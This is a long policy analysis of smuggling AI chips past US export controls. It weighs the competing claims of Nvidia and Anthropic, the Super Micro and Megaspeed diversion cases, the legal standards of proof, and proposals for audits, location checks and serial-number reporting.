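Neither case, then, involved a known attempt to get around the AI chip controls. Anthropic could have seen this in the baby bump case, because the title of the article it cited includes the words "Intel Alder Lake CPUs". Nvidia was wrong to imply that the stories were invented, but right that they were poor evidence about AI hardware. It also answered a stronger claim than Anthropic had made, because Anthropic had not mentioned large or heavy electronics. Anthropic could have used a better example, The Wall Street Journal's story of the student who carried six Nvidia AI chips in his luggage.

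Two larger examples in the submission also have problems. Anthropic cited an operation that sent 53,000 "banned American chips" worth $12 million to China through South Korea. That is about $226 a chip, less than a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they were almost certainly not advanced AI chips. The operation also began in August 2020, two years before the AI chip controls. Anthropic also wrote that Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek, but the charges were for lying to suppliers, and the authorities did not know for certain where the servers had ended up.

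Anthropic's broader claim is much better supported than its examples. It warned that shell companies in third countries were buying controlled chips and passing them on, with some deals worth more than $100 million. Press investigations had already described deals of that size, and the Super Micro indictment later described a much bigger scheme of the same kind.

### Super Micro and the other interested companies

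Super Micro says its employees deceived it. The indictment partly supports this, because it describes compliance staff who put holds on suspicious shipments. But one of the people accused of getting those holds lifted was a co-founder who sat on the board, so the company is hard to separate from the employees it says deceived it. In August 2026, Super Micro said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, but that statement doesn't cover leaders who had already left.

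The charges do not seem to have damaged Super Micro's main business relationship. On an earnings call in May 2026, less than two months after the indictment, the company said it was expanding its partnerships, "especially with Nvidia". Warren quotes the remark in her June letter and notes that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner.

Warren also cites Culper Research, which alleged in May 2026 that more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue still depended on China, through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short-seller and profits when the share price falls, so its figure needs at least as much checking as Nvidia's denials.

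| Company | Public position on diversion | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Denied it in 2025; admitted smuggling in December 2026 | Wants fewer limits on sales; about 9 per cent of its $216 billion revenue in fiscal 2026 came from China and Hong Kong |
| Anthropic | Called smuggling a major threat and asked for tighter rules | Competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips |
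| Super Micro | Says employees deceived it | Wants to avoid liability and keep its supply of Nvidia chips |
| Megaspeed | Denies wrongdoing | Is under criminal investigation |
| Culper Research | Alleges that smuggling supports Nvidia's revenue | Gains if Nvidia's shares fall |

Nvidia's financial interest extends beyond lawful sales to China. Nvidia has usually already sold a smuggled chip at full price, so stricter checks on buyers could also reduce its revenue in Southeast Asia.

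Anthropic's interests are mixed. It wrote in its submission that a shortage of chips was holding back American AI developers, so limits on foreign purchases could leave more chips for Anthropic. Slashdot's *Nvidia and Anthropic Publicly Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls* points out that Anthropic's backers include Amazon and Google, both of which design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. But Anthropic also trains models on Nvidia chips, so it has a reason not to annoy its supplier.

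A claim that serves the speaker's commercial interest can still be true, but a statement against that interest deserves extra weight. Huang's admission in December is the clearest example. Even so, the extra weight is limited, because by then a participant in the Super Micro scheme had pleaded guilty and flat denial had become very difficult.

### Which claims depend on trust

The companies' statements mix four kinds of claim, and a false claim of one kind doesn't damage the others equally.

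Claims about evidence, such as "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", can be checked against court files and news archives, and one good counterexample can refute them. Anthropic's account of the lobsters is also a claim about evidence, and it fails in the same way.

Anyone can assess a claim about whether smuggling is physically plausible without trusting the company that makes it. Huang's argument that two-ton systems are too heavy to smuggle fails because freight companies can carry them. Nvidia's argument that smuggled data centres won't work without its support is better, but Chinese customers keep paying far above the list price, which is evidence against it.

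Outsiders can seldom check a company's assurances about its own compliance. When Nvidia said that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be, it published no count, serial numbers or list of sites, so readers had to rely on its competence and honesty. These assurances therefore lose the most credibility when a claim of "no evidence" turns out to be false. Either Nvidia had not looked hard enough, in which case its inspections may have been poor too, or it had seen warning signs and left them out, in which case it may do so again. Similar caution applies to Huang's Senate statement that Nvidia had never sold to a customer "it believed" was diverting chips, because that could be true of a company that avoided finding out.

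A company's argument about policy can be right even if its statements about diversion are unreliable. Huang and his allies argue that when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which then has the money and the users to improve its chips and compete abroad. In his Senate statement, he described the principle as building "the world's AI infrastructure" on American technology. Other people can check the steps of that argument by looking at how many chips Huawei makes, how good they are and who trains models on them, none of which depends on what Huang knew about Megaspeed.

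The evidence for Nvidia's argument is mixed. Huawei acknowledged that its processors helped to train DeepSeek's V4, which fits the argument. But DePue found the pattern of Nvidia chips in the newest models of nine out of ten Chinese developers, so most of them had not stopped using Nvidia chips by late 2026. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic cited estimates that Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that only 20 per cent of units of an earlier Huawei chip were made without defects. These figures are old now, but anyone can update them, unlike an assurance about Megaspeed's warehouses. Feith argued, against Huang, that selling chips to China helps it compete with American companies in other markets. Settling that also requires facts about those markets.

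Diversion does affect one premise of Nvidia's argument, Huang's statement in April 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". The 9 per cent of revenue in the table doesn't contradict this, because that financial year ended in January 2026 and began before the H20 needed a licence. But a market share based on Nvidia's own sales leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about a third of China's computing power. If that is even roughly right, the controls had pushed fewer customers towards Huawei than "zero" suggests. Smuggling would then weaken both Nvidia's argument and the claim that the controls were keeping chips out of China.

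Some arguments for licensed sales assume, without saying so, that the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology. Nvidia made this claim in its licence applications, and Huang defended it at the hearing. Two days earlier, he had told the House that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips at all. But Chinese military units have requested Nvidia chips by name in public tenders, and a blacklisted university that does military research bought two H200s in October 2026. The case for licensed sales should not rest on this assumption without evidence from a source other than Nvidia.

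Under the same test, Anthropic's mistakes hurt its credibility less, mainly because it asked readers to take less on trust. It had no chips to account for, and it cited sources that readers could look up. Its proposal to lower the number of chips that a buyer in most countries could order without review (then about 1,700 H100s, worth $40 million) doesn't depend on the lobster smuggling case. But three of its cases did not involve AI chips, as far as anyone can tell, and it overstated another. Readers should check its other examples before repeating them, and should not treat its account of smuggling as independent research.

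Huang told the House on 1 December that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America. Legislators can test that view with data on Huawei's output and on what Chinese developers would do with the chips. If Nvidia also promises that the chips would stay with approved buyers, its record since May 2025 is a good reason to ask for serial numbers.

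## What evidence each export rule needs

Prosecutors need much stronger evidence of diversion to send someone to prison than licensing officers need to turn down a buyer. A newspaper report that would fail in court can still be a good reason to hold up a shipment. A rule for a whole country instead requires an estimate of how common diversion is there, which no single case can provide, even if prosecutors prove it.

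### Legal standards of proof

The strictest standard applies to crimes. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to "willfully" break the export rules, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to help someone else do it. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. If the allegation about dummy servers in the Super Micro case is true, the servers would be strong evidence of that knowledge, because someone who thinks a sale is legal has little reason to stage an inspection.

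Wilfulness is much harder to prove where the law was unclear. BIS published an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A prosecutor who charged an executive over an ordinary rental of computing power to a Chinese customer in 2025 would have to explain why the executive should not have relied on that opinion.

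The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties, usually without having to show that a violation was wilful. It only has to persuade an administrative judge that the violation more likely than not took place. The maximum penalty is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. On $510 million worth of servers, the maximum would be about $1 billion.

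Officials need even less evidence to put an organisation on the Entity List. They must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) restates this test, which was already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Officials must be able to name the facts, but they don't have to prove that any chip reached China.

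Megaspeed probably met this test by December 2025. Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand of the more than 68,000 Blackwells Megaspeed had imported, and Megaspeed had not let them look inside some boxes, though it is unclear when officials learned of this. These facts pointed to a significant risk even if every missing server was in a warehouse. Officials may have had other reasons to wait, since a listing could have alerted suspects in a criminal investigation and would have hurt Megaspeed's lawful customers.

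The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two related powers that are useful against front companies. BIS says it can list an address with a high diversion risk, after which sellers need a licence for listed goods whenever a company using that address takes part in the sale. A smuggler can replace a shell company in days, so listing an address that several shells have shared may work for longer than listing one company. BIS can also notify an individual exporter that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer. This is quick and discreet, but it binds only the exporter that receives the notice, so a notice to Nvidia about Megaspeed would not have stopped a server maker from selling to Megaspeed.

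| Decision | What the law asks for | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful act | Messages about hiding the destination, with shipping records or a witness |
| Civil penalty | A violation that is more likely than not | Invoices and freight papers for an unlicensed shipment |
| Entity List addition | Reasonable cause, from specific and articulable facts | A large unexplained gap between a buyer's imports and its working servers |
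| Seller's duty to inquire | A red flag | An empty office, or an order far beyond the buyer's means |
| Licence rule for a country | A finding of risk, with no set threshold | An estimate of the share of the country's chips that leave illegally |

### What a red flag obliges a seller to do

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells exporters to look for red flags, ask about any they find, and hold the sale if the answers don't resolve them. Without a red flag, an exporter can normally rely on what the buyer has declared. BIS also warns exporters against "self-blinding", which means discouraging a customer from sharing awkward information.

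If a seller ignores a red flag, officials can later treat the seller as having had knowledge. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. This matters for the November 2026 rule because, according to Morrison Foerster, its restriction on data centres serving Chinese companies applies when the seller has "knowledge" of that use. A news story can therefore have legal effects even if it doesn't prove diversion. For example, once a newspaper has reported that a customer's office is empty, a seller who keeps shipping without asking about it will find it hard to claim ignorance.

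In May 2025, BIS published guidance with red flags specific to AI chips, including a buyer that had never bought such chips before October 2022 and a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling to run them. Evidence for a list like this is easy to find, because BIS needs only a few examples of how front companies behave. Even the anonymous smugglers who described their methods to The Information were useful, though nobody could check how many chips they had sold. But smugglers can also learn from a published list what to fake, such as the leases in the Super Micro case.

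An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), shifted the burden of proof to the factories that make and package chips. They must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or they can show otherwise, and the 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show it. Presumptions like this make sense when the company has access to facts that the government lacks. BIS could also presume, for resale, that a server has been diverted if its owner can't produce it.

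### Rules for whole countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions for some buyers, and would have controlled the weights of certain AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. At the time, the public had very little evidence about how common diversion was. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was still the 12,500 chips from its 2023 study, and it did not publish its much higher estimate until June 2025. BIS may have had better figures that it could not publish. The rule was also meant to influence where companies built large AI data centres, and smuggling estimates could not show whether that was a good idea.

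BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The administration could reasonably have argued that worldwide licensing was too burdensome for the amount of diversion it would prevent, without relying on Jensen Huang's claim that there was no diversion. But the withdrawal left most sales to Southeast Asia without a licence requirement for another 18 months, during which Megaspeed imported about $787 million worth of GB300s. A licence requirement would at least have made the applicant name the end user.

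The November 2026 rule restored the requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the risk of diversion in these countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. Supporting the first description requires a normal rate for comparison, while the second also requires a judgement about consequences. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule contains no country-by-country account of the evidence.

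Public cases support listing four of the rule's five countries. American prosecutors have described routes through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and Taiwanese prosecutors described one through Indonesia, where Megaspeed also imported chips. None of the main public cases involves Brazil. Commerce may have secret evidence about Brazil, or may expect smugglers to go there next, but outsiders can't tell which. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam and India, which the rule leaves out, and alleged smugglers also used Japan and Taiwan. The Secretary of Commerce can respond to new routes by adding countries to the list.

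The rule exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided the seller meets reporting requirements. This spares large cloud companies a lot of paperwork, but a Texas shell company like Hao Global could also formally qualify if it opened a site in Malaysia. BIS would then have to catch it from the reports.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first. There was a decent argument for skipping that step, since Megaspeed had rushed to buy before the diffusion rule was due to start, and another long notice period could have caused another rush. But Malaysian and Thai buyers could not challenge the evidence before the rule applied to them. They have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

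BIS also threatens consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that "tolerate evasion". Justifying them would require evidence about a government's conduct, which a high diversion rate alone can't provide. Singapore's police spent a year investigating Megaspeed and charged three other men with fraud, so it would be hard to accuse Singapore of tolerating evasion just because smugglers used its companies.

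### H200 licences and an empty office

Officials who license sales to China have to judge one buyer at a time. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Commerce says that under its January 2026 policy, applicants who meet extra security requirements get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter.

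Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). Together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Very few H200s had reached China by July. McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips "were shipped" to such companies, but that percentage is for approvals, not shipments.

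McGuire also doubted that Commerce had carried out any serious security review, and the totals can't settle that. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself ban chip sales. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Evidence about the review itself would be more useful. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Investigators could test this by comparing the dates on the files and asking what staff checked before each approval.

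The New York Times made the most specific criticism in early November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the newspaper's reporters found empty offices at the addresses of two Chinese companies approved to buy H200s, and that receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies. One was New Matrix, a Beijing firm that Commerce had cleared to assemble H200 servers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) reports that the newspaper tied New Matrix to Wise Road, a blacklisted company.

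New Matrix's empty office and the reported tie to Wise Road are together a very good reason to suspend the licence until someone has seen the factory. The empty office is a red flag, but it doesn't prove that New Matrix is a front company, which may have moved, and a firm that assembles servers would do the work in a factory. A licensing officer doesn't need proof, because a mistaken suspension only delays a sale, while the United States can't recall a chip from China. Nvidia halted its H200 sales to China on 17 November anyway, so a suspension after that date would have cost it nothing.

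BIS should also have been able to find this out before the approval. In May, Reuters put the number of approved H200 buyers at about ten, and BIS completes about 1,800 end-use checks a year. American officers need the Chinese government's agreement to visit, but Commerce could refuse a licence if the government doesn't agree.

Mast's announcement goes further than the newspaper did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) refers to Nvidia's requests to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". The word "possible" matters because the announcement gives no evidence that any of these firms smuggled a chip.

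### A worked example

Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled through 2025, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The 90 per cent interval runs from about 1.3 to 7 per cent, and whether that uncertainty matters depends on the decision the estimate is used for.

Suppose a licence rule costs lawful buyers $250 for each chip in paperwork and delay, which is 1 per cent of a $25,000 price, and that it stops half of all diversion. The rule is worth having if the harm it prevents, per diverted chip, exceeds this:

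break-even harm = cost per lawful chip × lawful share ÷ (diverted share × share of diversion stopped)

The table shows the result across the interval, and smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power. The share assumes that China's other sources stay at about 1.3 million H100e, the figure implied by Epoch AI's statement that smuggled chips make up a third of that computing power. The comparison with remote access uses ChinaTalk's figures, which imply about 1 million H100e.

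| | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (H100e) | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of world AI computing | 1.3% | 3% | 7% |
| Share of China's AI computing | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| Relative to remote access | 0.3 times | 0.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Break-even harm per diverted chip | $38,000 | $16,000 | $6,600 |

Many decisions would be the same whether smugglers moved 290,000 chips or 1.6 million. Prosecutors should charge people who forge end-user papers in either case. Entity List additions and red-flag duties concern particular companies, so the national total hardly affects them.

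Nearly all of the burden of a worldwide licence rule falls on lawful buyers. To justify that burden, the rule would have to prevent almost six times as much harm per diverted chip if the low estimate of diversion is right as it would if the high estimate is right. Under the low estimate, remote access also gave Chinese companies more than three times as much computing power as smuggling did, so officials should probably have dealt with remote access first, whereas under the high estimate smuggling was the bigger problem.

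The five-country rule needs the same calculation with figures for the countries it covers. Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion, and Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors from Taiwan in four months of 2025. If imports continued at that pace, the whole gap would equal about 17 per cent of one year's imports, and a smaller share of two years'. At a diversion rate of 10 per cent, the break-even harm falls to $4,500 per chip. These figures are rough, and smuggling may not explain the gap, but they suggest that requiring licences for exports to Malaysia is much easier to justify than requiring them worldwide.

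Nobody knows how much harm each diverted chip does, but it must vary widely. A chip in an online shop's recommendation system probably does little damage to American security. DePue's central estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro was only 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, so an undetected scheme as large as the alleged Super Micro one could equip many such projects. Missing one large buyer may do more damage than missing hundreds of small ones.

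The rules also burden some lawful buyers more than others. Thai data-centre operators face tighter controls while American cloud companies can use the exemption, which could give the American companies an advantage in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). A Thai company that has never diverted chips could lose customers to an American competitor only because its servers arrive later. The harm could last if the company turns to Chinese chips. Fast decisions for buyers who have already passed an inspection would reduce this harm.

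### Inspectors, location checks and informants

Whether a measure for finding diverted chips works matters more than exactly how much diversion there is. BIS has asked for $215 million more in fiscal 2027 than it had in 2026. At $25,000 per H100e, Epoch AI's interval puts the value of the chips smuggled in 2025 between $4.7 billion and $32.5 billion. The whole increase would equal at most 5 per cent of that value, and it would pay for all of BIS's work, not just its work on chips. More inspectors are a sensible investment even at the low end of the range, provided they test working machines and keep the records that the Inspector General's auditors often could not find.

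Mandatory location checks are cheap if the software is free and most operators already connect their servers to the internet. In that case, even a diversion rate of 1.3 per cent could justify them. Legislators need technical evidence on how often a compliant data centre fails the test and how easily a smuggler can pass it. The total number of smuggled chips is very little help with either question. Congress could require a trial in which one team tries to defeat the system, with the results going to BIS.

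Rewards for informants need even less evidence about the total amount of diversion. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. An informant would receive at least $1 million from a $10 million fine. By comparison, the student who carried six chips from Singapore said he had earned $600. Large schemes need warehouse workers, brokers and accountants, any of whom could decide to report the scheme because the reward is worth more than the job.

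Insiders can also supply evidence of intent, which inspectors usually can't. If an inspector finds a fake server, an employee may know who ordered it and why. The main weakness of paying informants from fines is that BIS can't collect a large fine from a shell company with no assets, so informants would have more reason to report a big server maker than a firm like Hao Global. A fund that pays for information even when BIS collects nothing would help. False tips are a smaller problem as long as BIS checks each tip before acting against the company.

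### What smuggling implies for the controls

Critics of the controls argue that smuggling shows they have failed. Testing this requires comparing the chips China obtained with those it would have bought without controls. Licence records show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China in six months, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Several suppliers may have applied to serve the same buyer, so the true demand was probably lower. But if smuggling were an easy substitute for lawful purchase, few companies would have bothered to apply. Prices in Shenzhen of at least five times the American level also suggest that the controls made chips scarce.

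The critics have a better argument if the goal was to stop leading Chinese developers from training strong models at all. Each developer needs only a few thousand chips to do that, and four had apparently used Blackwells by late 2026. Controls can fail at this goal even if they leave China with far fewer chips, so anyone who says the controls have worked or failed should say which goal they mean.

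Supporters often conclude instead that enforcement is too weak. The evidence for this is fairly strong, and includes the missing inspection records and Megaspeed's purchases after Nvidia had stopped supplying it. The incentives to smuggle are also large. With a server priced at $550,000 in America and $3.2 million in Shenzhen, a smuggler could lose 80 per cent of shipments to customs and still cover the cost of the hardware, so seizures alone won't stop the trade. Fines may not stop it either. When the price in China was double the American price, a smuggler's gain was about equal to the value of the goods. The maximum civil penalty is twice that value, but if the authorities catch a quarter of schemes, the expected penalty is only half the value of the goods. Prison is harder to offset with profits, which is a good reason to spend money on prosecutions.

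Smuggling alone doesn't prove that enforcement is too weak, because some goods get past even very good enforcement. Officials would need to show that more enforcement reduces smuggling. The rise in Shenzhen prices in the autumn of 2026 might be a sign that it does, but Beijing's import limits and worries about licensed supply could also have pushed prices up.

A third view is that smuggling matters less than what the government allows. By ChinaTalk's figures, remote access supplied more than twice as much computing power as smuggling up to the end of 2025. BIS also approved sales of 879,868 chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips, since an H200 does about as much computing as an H100. If sellers had delivered all of them, six months of licences would probably have supplied more computing power than several years of smuggling. But they delivered far fewer, and Nvidia's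 $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would cover about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each.

This view was probably right about quantities until November 2026, though it treats different kinds of access as equal. Nobody abroad can switch off a smuggled server the way a cloud company can cut off a tenant. Smugglers also bring in Blackwells, which no licence allows. Now that large-scale remote access needs a licence, some Chinese companies that used to rent chips in Malaysia may try to buy smuggled ones. BIS should watch for this in 2027, because a rule that moved customers from rented servers to smuggled ones would leave the United States with less control.

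### Random audits and serial numbers

Officials will keep guessing about diversion rates until they inspect buyers they have no reason to suspect. BIS could set aside 50 of its yearly checks, less than 3 per cent, for data centres chosen at random. The selection method affects how likely these checks are to include a diverter. Suppose one company in 100 diverts chips, but those companies have bought 5 per cent of the region's chips. If every company has an equal chance of selection, 50 visits will miss all the diverters about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance of selection is proportional to the number of chips bought, that falls to about 8 per cent.

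Fifty visits would still give only a crude estimate. Diversion tends to be concentrated, so testing 20 servers at one site reveals much less than testing one server at each of 20 sites. In the worst case, where each site has either all of its chips or none, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the true rate were 5 per cent. Inspectors could tell a rate of 1 per cent from one of 15 per cent, but not 3 per cent from 7. With 400 visits, the margin would be about 2 points. Leaving out refusals would make the estimate unreliable, so BIS should make access a condition of every licence in the five countries and publish the number of companies that refuse.

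Inspectors also need a list of the servers that should be at each site, and company accounts don't include one. Nvidia now assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*), and it acknowledges that it may ship the products elsewhere. The serial-number reporting that CNAS proposed for large transfers would help fill this gap, especially if server makers also had to send BIS a list of the machines they sold.

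Reporting would also make cases easier to prove. Prosecutors now have to trace a server to China or show that someone planned to send it there. If owners had to report every large transfer, an owner whose server was missing and who had filed no report would be in violation, and BIS could impose a civil penalty without knowing where the server went. A smuggler could still file a false report, but the report would have a date and a name on it, making it useful evidence of a wilful act.

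The burden on honest companies should be modest, since data centres already keep inventories of their equipment for insurance and repairs. Companies would reasonably want BIS to keep the details confidential, so it could publish only each country's totals for chips reported by owners, chips tested by inspectors, and chips missing. After a year or two, Commerce could use those figures to decide whether Brazil belongs on the list and whether Vietnam should be added.
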